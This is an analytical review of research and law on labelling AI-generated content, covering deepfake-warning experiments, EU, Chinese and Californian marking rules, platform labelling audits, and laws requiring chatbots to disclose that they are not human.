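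The study was large enough to make this null result informative. The confidence interval for the comparison with unlabeled messages extends about 2 points in either direction, so the label probably removed no more than a fifth of the messages' effect. The comparison with messages labeled as written by a human expert is less certain. Among participants who believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, and older people reacted significantly worse to the AI label than to the human one. But the comparison with unlabeled messages matters more, because human writing would carry no label under most proposed laws.

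Some features of the experiment may have made the AI label less damaging to the messages than a real label would be. The label called the model an "expert", a flattering description that no law requires. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people hold firm views, to give the messages room to persuade, and had GPT-4o rely on evidence and expert endorsement. Readers of a moving personal story might react much more strongly to learning that AI wrote it.

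Other research has found mixed effects of disclosure on persuasion. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites a study in which disclosure did not significantly affect whether people followed a language model's moral advice. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarizes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect.

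A label hasn't necessarily failed if readers respond to an accurate, well-reasoned message the same way regardless of who wrote it. One danger Gallegos and colleagues describe is that a small group could flood platforms with AI messages and create a false impression of public support. Readers could not learn from an AI label that a thousand posts came from the same group. They would need a different disclosure that identifies who was behind the posts.

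### Fake confessions

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic video that appears to show someone saying or doing something they did not. In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people disregard a deepfake when they know it is fake. The researchers made their own videos so that nobody would have already seen them. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger.

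Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake." A control group in the bribery experiments saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the person's guilt on a seven-point scale, with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answer. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

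| Experiment | Participants | Fake video, no warning | Fake video, warning | Those who accepted it was fake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 175 | n/a | 53.3% | 53.8% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 (burger) | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% | n/a |

The fifth column covers only people who had read a warning and said afterward that they thought the video was a deepfake. In experiment 2, some of them had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. About half of the people in this column still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

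In experiment 2, the warning did remove roughly half of the fake video's influence. The video raised the share who blamed Carter from about 10 to 87 percent without a warning, but only to 47 percent with one. This is the effect on people who were shown the warning. If only 38 percent of viewers noticed it, as with the German note about ChatGPT, it would remove about 20 percent of the influence. If 11 percent noticed it, as estimated for the label under the British news picture, it would remove about 6 percent.

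Warnings also reduced belief in genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely described the real bribery video as a deepfake, the share who blamed Carter because of it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. The general warning that deepfakes exist didn't make people more likely to think either video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. Both results would help a guilty politician dismiss a real recording as AI-generated, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend.

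The main weakness of these experiments is that John Carter is fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that people readily judge characters in films, and few would call a film's villain innocent because the film is fiction. They offer this as a reason to take the answers seriously, but it also suggests that some participants may have been describing what happened in the story. The written answers showed no sign of this, though Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule it out. The groups that saw a fake video with a specific warning were also small, with 34 to 75 people each.

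Two larger experiments, with 1,250 British participants each, produced the same pattern. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave people a written account of a hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman claiming she had seen a local politician driving the car. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false made people less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had seen no video.

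In the second experiment, the researchers also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the fraud convictions together reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with introducing the witness as a doctor and giving no warning. These larger samples make chance an unlikely explanation for the results, but the accident and the politician were still invented.

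PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an American and Dutch study that used deepfakes of real politicians. One showed Nancy Pelosi appearing to sympathize with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and another showed the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. The videos damaged the politicians' reputations even though viewers found them less believable. Doubting a video isn't the same as reading a label that says it is fake, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to invented characters.

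### Why people still rely on a video they know is fake

Psychologists have long known that false information can affect people's judgments even after a clear correction. They call this the continued influence effect. Jurors, for example, can be swayed by evidence that a judge has told them to disregard.

Spearing and colleagues explain the effect using mental models, the accounts people build of what happened and why. A correction leaves an uncomfortable gap in the account, and people fill it with whatever information they have, including the claim they have just learned is unreliable. In the hit-and-run case, somebody must have been driving. Participants who rejected the witness's accusation had no other suspect, and many went back to suspecting the politician.

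This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. If it is right, a warning should work much better when it comes with an alternative, such as evidence that somebody else was driving. The explanation also fits the bribery video less well, because participants had no crime to explain until they watched it. They may just have believed what they saw. Of the 28 participants in experiment 2 who read the specific warning and thought the video was fake, 20 mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual defects, and only 12 mentioned the warning.

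If a labeled deepfake still affects viewers' opinion of the person in it, the main cause is probably not that they forget it was fake, at least in the short term. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, participants watched labeled real and fake videos of President Biden and then had to recall whether each statement came from a real or a fake one. They correctly identified 93.8 percent of the deepfake statements and 84.2 percent of the real ones.

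If the mental model theory is correct, "This video is fake" is a weaker correction than "This video is fake, and Carter was abroad that week." But somebody has to investigate to write the longer version, and a law that makes creators disclose their use of AI produces only the shorter one. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that policymakers should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes as well as labeling them.

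### Misleading images and the choice of label

Labels had a clearer benefit in two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues on misleading AI images. Participants first said whether they would share or otherwise interact with the post they saw. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim. Every label tested reduced belief, and the average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

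Harm-based wording tended to reduce belief more than "AI-generated" did. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. A reduction of 0.14 is small, and would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabeled group to roughly its 44th percentile. In the second experiment, a label that described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading worked well, reducing belief by 0.34 standard deviations, although combining the two messages didn't make either more powerful.

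The difference was bigger in what people said they would do. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect in either experiment on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share or like it. People often share things for reasons other than accuracy, and someone who finds a picture funny may not care that AI made it.

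| | Process-based label ("AI-generated") | Harm-based label ("False," "Misleading") |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must establish first | That AI made or altered the item | That the item misleads |
| Effect on belief in misleading images | Small reduction | Similar or somewhat larger reduction |
| Effect on intended sharing | Little or none | Reduction in one experiment, weaker in the other |
| Main risk | Doubt about accurate AI content | Mistaken or disputed judgments about truth |

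The German Instagram study described earlier found that "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels had almost identical effects on belief, so the advantage of harm-based wording is not well established for belief, though it is somewhat better supported for sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a platform that labels all AI content, most of which is harmless, may want a label that has little effect on sharing. A legislature that wants to slow the spread of misinformation would need harm-based labels, which a duty to disclose AI use does not produce.

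These results can be reconciled with those of Gallegos and colleagues. Learning that AI made a picture of an event removes a reason to believe the event happened, but an argument is no weaker because AI wrote it. The fake confessions are more troubling because the video was the only real evidence of guilt, and many viewers still relied on it after the label had discredited it.

### Side effects on accurate content

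A label is more useful if it reduces belief in false content without doing the same to true content. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Half of them saw an AI icon and a sentence at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The sample came from randomly selected addresses, so it represents the public better than the online survey volunteers used in most experiments on AI labels.

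The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about online misinformation. The result for support is consistent with Gallegos and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that labels don't reduce persuasion. Participants rated the policy only after reading, so the article may not have persuaded anyone, in which case the label had no persuasion to undo.

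Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues expected this to strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but it weakened the effect. Judging by the figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many British adults had heard little about generative AI. Part of the distrust may therefore have been surprise, and the same label may have less effect now that far more people use AI.

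The labels that Altay and Gilardi tested on headlines likewise made people more skeptical but no better at telling true from false.

In an experiment in China, labeling health posts as AI-generated removed the difference in credibility between true and false posts. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were true and four were false, and some carried a red label disclosing that they were AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated the true posts about 0.8 points higher than the false ones on a five-point scale. The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound more factual.

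The drop in credibility for true posts fits the British and American findings, but the rise for false posts conflicts with most other evidence. Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced belief in false headlines, and Wittenberg and colleagues found the same for misleading images. The Chinese result also rests on only four false posts, and the effect varied widely between topics. The label raised the credibility of false posts by about 1.05 points for food safety and, by implication, only about 0.4 points for disease prevention.

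The closest thing to a replication, Li and Yang's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility* (2024), used the same online panel in April 2024. It showed 800 people true and false health news and advertisements, with or without AI labels. The labels had no significant overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Opposite effects on true and false items could cancel out in an overall average, but the effects on accuracy and credibility did not differ significantly between the two. The effect on sharing did differ, and labels slightly increased people's willingness to share false items.

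Li and Yang also recruited the whole labeled group before the unlabeled group, so their participants were not truly assigned at random and the groups may have differed in other ways. Their study is inconclusive, but it casts doubt on an effect as large as 0.7 points. Labels might give false posts a small boost in China, where attitudes to AI are more favorable. One small experiment doesn't justify abandoning labeling, but it is a good reason to test labels on true and false content separately.

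### Political and commercial advertisements

A political advertisement can combine an argument with invented footage, so an AI disclaimer on it could fail in either of the ways described above. Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment by Carrella and colleagues on a related notice, which warned people that a political message had been microtargeted, or tailored to their personal characteristics. The warning had no significant effect on how persuasive the message was.

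Disclaimers may have more effect on what people think of the advertiser. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research on commercial advertising in which people who saw an AI disclosure assumed the ad had taken little effort and the product was poor. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points, and by more for handmade products.

A company that discloses AI use in a commercial ad is also the one harmed by the disclosure, so it has a reason to avoid AI or hide it. With an attack ad, the person who needs protection is the opponent. If a campaign adds the required disclaimer to a synthetic video of its opponent insulting veterans, voters might think less of the campaign for using AI and still think less of the opponent because of the video. The disclaimer would protect the opponent directly only if it made voters disregard the insult, though fear of a backlash might discourage the campaign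 from making the ad.

An experiment on political disclaimers should therefore measure opinions of both candidates and include a group that sees no ad, like Clark and Lewandowsky's control group, which heard no confession. Without this group, researchers could tell whether the disclaimer reduced the damage to the opponent but not how much damage remained.

### The limits of survey experiments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from online surveys, in which people often answer questions about a single item. They say whether they would share a post, but researchers don't observe whether they actually do. Wittenberg and colleagues expect such answers to correlate with real behavior but not match it exactly.

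Some differences between these studies and real life probably make labels look more effective than they are. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, which few platforms would do. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner under the image, and some of their participants said they missed it at first, even with only one post to look at. Surveys also usually measure opinions within minutes, so they can't show how long a label's effect lasts.

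The low stakes could bias the results in the other direction. Participants lose nothing by misjudging a fictional official, whereas a voter or juror might think harder about a warning. Most of the experiments also date from 2022 to 2024, and people's reactions to the words "AI-generated" may have changed since.

A 2026 evidence review by the Social Science Research Council similarly found that content labels modestly reduce perceived credibility on average, but that their effects vary widely by design and context and that they are not reliable on their own. It found that the most consistently effective countermeasure was corrective information that reaches people before the false claim.

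Experiments on live platforms, like the earlier one on cookie banners, could answer many of the remaining questions. A social media company could hide AI labels from a small random share of users and compare how often the two groups shared the same posts, reported them or looked for more information. It would have to do this before a law made the labels compulsory. After that, it could only compare different label designs.

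## Compulsory marking of AI content in China and the European Union

China made AI labels compulsory on September 1, 2025, and the European Union followed on August 2, 2026. Both require visible labels and machine-readable marks. An AI generator can embed the machine-readable mark when it creates a file, so a platform can in principle label a deceptive video even if the person who posts it doesn't disclose the use of AI.

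### Who has to do what

Under China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, a company that runs an AI generator must put a visible or audible label on output that could confuse the public. It must also record in the file's metadata that AI made the content and which company supplied the service. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label content as AI-generated if the metadata shows this, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform itself has found traces of AI. Users can request output without the visible label, but the company must then explain the users' obligations to them and keep a record for at least six months.

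Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generators under their own name, to put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text that their systems produce. Deployers, the organizations and professionals who use those systems, must visibly label deepfakes by the time anyone first sees them, and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark to do so. The definition of a deepfake includes realistic scenes that could plausibly have happened, such as a convincing video of an invented flood. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health.

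The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists the main exemptions. Providers don't have to mark source code or the results of standard editing. Deployers don't have to label text if a qualified person has reviewed its substance. Satire and fiction need only a discreet notice. The broadest exemption is for personal use. Someone who privately makes a deepfake and posts it on social media is outside the Act, unless they regularly make money from doing so. For everyone else, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement.

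The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, gave generators available before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms the December date. The extension did not apply to the labeling of deepfakes, but it meant that audits from the autumn of 2026 mostly tested generators that did not yet have to mark their output.

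The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the marking and labeling duties. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by November 18, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor the image generator Midjourney was on the list. Both must still obey the law and prove in some other way that their marks are adequate.

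California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. It requires the companies behind popular generators to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and, as LeeYouk notes, to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to August 2, 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the generator | Visible label and metadata | Machine-readable mark | Hidden mark, plus a visible label if the user wants one |
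| Person who posts the content | Must declare it | Must label deepfakes, unless the use is personal | No duty |
| Platform | Must check for marks and add a label | No direct duty to label | Must read and show marks from 2027 |

The platform row matters most for viewers, because they can't see a machine-readable mark unless a platform turns it into a label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce "systemic risks," such as threats to elections. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Official guidance on elections recommends labels more firmly, but a platform can still argue that other measures are enough.

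### From the generator to the viewer

An AI tool that follows the EU code marks each video it makes in two ways. It attaches metadata recording that AI made the video, with a digital signature that exposes any tampering. It also adds an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, says only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata. C2PA is an industry coalition's standard, and its records are known as Content Credentials.

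Metadata can carry a lot of detail but, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains, it can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file. People often do this without intending to deceive. Watermarks should survive compression and resizing, but a platform needs the right detector to find them. Text is harder to mark either way, so a company may instead keep a log of what its system has written and check disputed passages against it.

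Some videos are never marked. Anyone can download certain models and run them without adding a mark, and even large companies have been inconsistent. Meta sits on the steering committee of the C2PA coalition, but in March 2026 its AI tool did not seem to attach Content Credentials and used a different metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of the tool's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

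If the flood video reaches a platform with its marks intact, the platform has to look for them and then show viewers what it found. Nine platforms say they look for such marks, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, which takes a viewer one or two taps to open.

A viewer may then download the video and post it somewhere else. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label back into the file. The next platform may therefore have less information than the previous one, even if everyone who shared the video was honest.

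The EU code addresses only part of this. Signatories promise not to strip marks from files that people feed into their AI systems, but this doesn't cover a social network that compresses an upload. Signatories must also offer a free detector. A journalist who finds an unmarked-looking image has to try each company's detector in turn, and many companies don't have one. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies in August 2026, found six, and fooled all but one of them. The code gives signatories until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance by including information in each file about which detector to use. Google is already sharing its watermarking system, SynthID, with OpenAI, Nvidia and others (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

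### What happens to marked uploads

The simplest way to audit this system is to generate content, upload it and see whether a label appears. In October 2025 Indicator reported doing this with 516 posts on five platforms, which labeled 169 (33 percent). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes Indicator's repeat of the test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test on September 21, 2026, using 17 files from ten generators.

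| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The September sample is tiny and used a different mix of generators, so most of these changes could be noise. Instagram's improvement is probably real. It labeled 15 of 105 images in March, but all five files from the same three companies' tools in September. The audits can't show whether the law was responsible. Companies had a new deadline, but they had also been promising for years to label AI content and had just received embarrassing publicity.

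The four platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads in September. Files from one generator, Luma, had no machine-readable mark. Excluding those files, the platforms labeled 34 of 52, so they missed about a third of the content that software could have identified.

Adding more marks to a file did not guarantee that platforms would label it. Files from Google's Gemini carried signed metadata and a watermark, and the platforms labeled all seven uploads. OpenAI's files carried the same kinds of mark, but TikTok and YouTube together labeled none of their three uploads, while Instagram and X together labeled all four of theirs. YouTube had labeled every OpenAI item in the March audit. The Chinese generator Kling attached simpler metadata and a visible watermark, and the platforms labeled one of its seven uploads. A law that only requires generators to add marks would not fix the missing labels on OpenAI's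 files, because those files were already marked.

Even when a platform labels a test upload, viewers will not always see the label. In a larger sample of Instagram posts with AI labels, only 60 percent of the labels were visible without opening the description. If the same were true of the test uploads, about half of them would have had a visible label. The earlier experiments found that many viewers overlook even visible labels.

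### Labels on deepfakes already in circulation

Test uploads also make the system look more effective than it is, because the testers don't try to hide anything. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for words connected with public risks, such as "flood," "war" and "trump," and for words connected with AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand and identified 75 deepfakes.

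Of the 43 deepfakes found through risk-related searches, 14 (33 percent) had an AI label. Labels were more common on posts that the researchers found by searching for words like "madewithai," whose creators were open about using AI. This is what one would expect if labels mostly reach content whose creators don't mind them. Among the deepfakes whose views the researchers could count, the median was 160,000 views.

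With only 43 posts, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20 to 47 percent. A labeling rate of one third is just above the highest earlier break-even estimate, so labels at this rate may do some good on balance, but they leave most of the problem unsolved.

The true share may be lower. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. But five posts they judged unclear or genuine turned out to have an AI label, which suggests that the platforms' software sometimes detects AI content that experts miss. Platforms may also have removed some of the worst fakes before anyone could count them.

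Creators applied 42 percent of the labels on Instagram and 37 percent of those on TikTok. Earlier audits found that most labels came from creators, so the platforms now seem to be applying more of them themselves. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and the share of its posts with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July onward. Creators can remove a label based on this system's detection, but not one based on firmer evidence.

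### Enforcement in China

China has published much larger numbers. Four months after the rules took effect, the country's main AI generators had reportedly labeled more than 150 billion items. In February 2026, regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In March, six large platforms reported that in the previous month they had removed more than 37,000 videos, suspended more than 3,400 accounts and added labels to more than 600,000 videos, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026).

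Regulators have also acted against the companies that make the tools. In April they targeted CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The measures included inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problem and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

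These figures are evidence that China enforces its rules, but they don't measure how well the rules work. Calculating a labeling rate from the 600,000 added labels would require knowing how many videos needed one. Many of the numbers also cover more than AI. The March figures include staged marketing and invented dramas that creators presented as real. Yicai Global (2026) reported that regulators had taken down 520,000 short videos between January and May in a general campaign against misleading clips. A later campaign removed or penalized 5.6 million posts, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). That campaign targeted misinformation, violence and impersonation, much of which would have been illegal even with a label.

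An audit like the European one would be more informative. Researchers could upload marked and unmarked files to Douyin, Weibo and RedNote, and count how many of each are labelled. Chinese platforms must check for marks and European ones don't have to, so comparing the two audits would help show how much that duty increases labelling, although stricter censorship and heavier penalties would also affect the result.

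### Why people hide their use of AI

The best evidence that people lose trust by honestly disclosing their use of AI is a series of 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarizes. Participants trusted people less after such a disclosure because they saw working with AI as less legitimate. This happened even when participants already suspected that AI had been used. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference, but people lost even more trust when somebody else exposed them.

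That last result gives creators some reason to be open, but only if they expect to get caught. Let *D* be what a creator loses by disclosing, *E* what they lose if someone exposes them, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of exposure. A creator who cares only about these costs will stay silent if:

p(E + F) < D

Suppose disclosure means a loss of 10 points and exposure a loss of 15. With no fine, silence is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above 67 percent. Adding a fine worth 35 points lowers the threshold to 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the exemption for personal use matters. For private individuals in the EU, the fine, *F*, is zero, so the law doesn't change their calculation.

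For a deceiver, *D* is the whole profit from the deception. If a fake investment video would earn a scammer 100 points and a label would ruin it, even certain exposure and the same fine, 50 points in total, would not make labeling worthwhile. Stopping the scammer takes a penalty large enough to make the scam unprofitable, which should come from fraud law rather than disclosure law.

Creators seem to behave much as this reasoning predicts. Dibia describes research by Chakrabarty and colleagues on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. Software detected a lot of AI text in some of the books. These books sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from books without any AI text, and none of them disclosed the use of AI. Detection software makes mistakes, so some of their writers may have had nothing to disclose, but that can hardly explain why none did.

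The trust penalty may not be permanent. Dibia also cites research that found the penalty when people believed that only some of the content came from AI. If nearly everyone used AI and said so, disclosure might reduce trust very little. When only a minority discloses, those honest users lose trust, while competitors who use the same tools appear to have done all the work themselves.

### Platforms that act on the information

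Machine-readable marks avoid some of this problem because the generator adds them regardless of what the user wants. They are also more useful if a platform does more with them than show a label. A recommendation system can treat a million marked videos differently without relying on viewers to notice labels, so label fatigue doesn't affect it.

The music streaming service Deezer receives close to 90,000 wholly AI-made tracks each day, and on the busiest days they outnumber all other uploads. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026).

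The gap between uploads and listening does not prove that Deezer's policy works. New tracks compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by human musicians also get few listeners. A fair test would compare AI tracks with human tracks that unknown artists uploaded on the same day, or allow AI tracks into the recommendations of a random group of users. Still, leaving tracks out of recommendations very likely reduces how often people hear them.

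Deezer detects AI tracks with its own software and doesn't need the uploader or the generator to disclose them, so its result can't be credited to mandated disclosure. The company also has a commercial reason to act, because fake listening can divert royalties from real musicians, and up to 85 percent of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent in 2025. A social network that sells advertising has a weaker motive, since a synthetic video with 160,000 views can bring in money like any other.

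Some social networks have nonetheless started to limit AI content. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed on August 2, 2026, and LinkedIn introduced software that shows low-quality AI posts to fewer people, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. For platforms that can't build a detector as good as Deezer's, compulsory marks could supply the information such policies need. This is probably the most useful thing Article 50 can do, but it depends on platforms choosing to use the marks.

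The Chinese social network RedNote looks for AI content that creators have not declared, labels it and restricts its distribution, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). RedNote presented the policy as a response to China's labeling rules, so here a legal duty does seem to have led an intermediary to act. Because the restriction applies to undeclared content, creators who expect RedNote to catch them have a reason to declare it. In the inequality above, the policy raises the cost of exposure without raising the cost of disclosure. Demoting all AI content would give creators another reason to hide it, so a platform that did this couldn't rely on what they declare.

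Labeling mistakes also become more serious when a platform acts on the label. Meta's "Made with AI" label annoyed photographers in 2024, but a musician or filmmaker whose work a platform wrongly demotes could lose much of their audience. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined the policies of 40 platforms and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when the platform mislabels their work as AI-generated.

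## Chatbots that must say they are not human

A company that runs a chatbot always knows that its users are talking to a machine. A duty to tell them so therefore avoids the detection problems that AI labels face on social media, where platforms often can't tell whether a video is synthetic. California introduced this duty in 2019 to stop bots from tricking people by posing as humans. New York and California have since extended it to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner over many conversations. Lawmakers worry that users will become emotionally dependent on these chatbots, but most of those users already know that they are talking to a machine.

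### From sales bots to companions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), known as the bot law, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that claims to be human but describes its product accurately therefore seems to be legal. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

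An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), was broader than the final law. It covered any undisclosed bot used with intent to mislead people. It also required platforms to respond to users' reports of such bots and send regular figures to the state's attorney general. The final law puts no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own. A bill to amend it stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

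The AI companion law in *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. The law covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

California followed on January 1, 2026, with *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025). It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do rather than how a company markets it, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). But adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human.

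| | California bot law | New York companion law | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | People whom a bot would otherwise deceive to make a sale or sway a vote | Every user | Users if a reasonable person would be misled, and all known minors |
| When | No set time | At the start (at most once a day), then every three hours | No set time for adults; every three hours for known minors |
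| Extra protection for minors | None | None | Reminder to take a break; measures against sexual content |
| Who can sue | Not specified | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

If an adult talks to a companion app for seven hours in one day, New York requires the app to display the notice three times, at the start, after three hours and after six hours. In California, the app may never have to display it, because a reasonable person who downloads an app that advertises AI friends would not mistake them for people. If the same adult chats for an hour each evening, the New York notice appears once a day, before the conversation starts.

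SB 243's reminders for minors applied only if the operator knew that a user was a minor, so a company that never asked about age could avoid giving most of them.

### What people do when they learn it is a bot

The two best-known experiments on identity disclosure date from 2019, before today's language models. Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was one, it sold about as much as proficient human salespeople. When it did so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers who were told were curter with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

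This effect is much larger than that of almost any AI label on social media, but it doesn't show that disclosure protected anyone. The chatbot made the same offer whether or not it disclosed that it was a chatbot, so customers who turned the offer down after the disclosure may have missed a product that suited them. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less, so the same disclosure would probably reduce sales less today.

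Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, as long as the players thought they were facing a human. Once players knew they were facing a bot, they cooperated less, and this continued even when the bot kept behaving well, so disclosure left people worse off in this game.

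Newer studies examine emotional support rather than sales and games. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reported nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants received supportive replies written by AI. Participants found the replies less empathetic when they thought the author was AI. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *Communications Psychology*, had nearly 500 people exchange personal questions and answers with a partner. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to an AI than to a human partner if they believed the AI was human. They felt less close when they were told it was AI, though some closeness still developed.

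Identity disclosure therefore matters more than an AI label on a policy argument, which barely changes how persuasive the argument is. The effect of a friend's sympathy or a salesperson's assurance depends partly on who offers it. But these experiments measured the effect of finding out, by comparing participants who learned they were dealing with a machine with others who thought they were dealing with a person. Neither group represents people who already know, such as someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for six months.

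### Reminding people of what they already know

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticized the reminder laws in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companion isn't human. Reminders are unlikely to weaken that attachment if it doesn't come from believing the chatbot is human.

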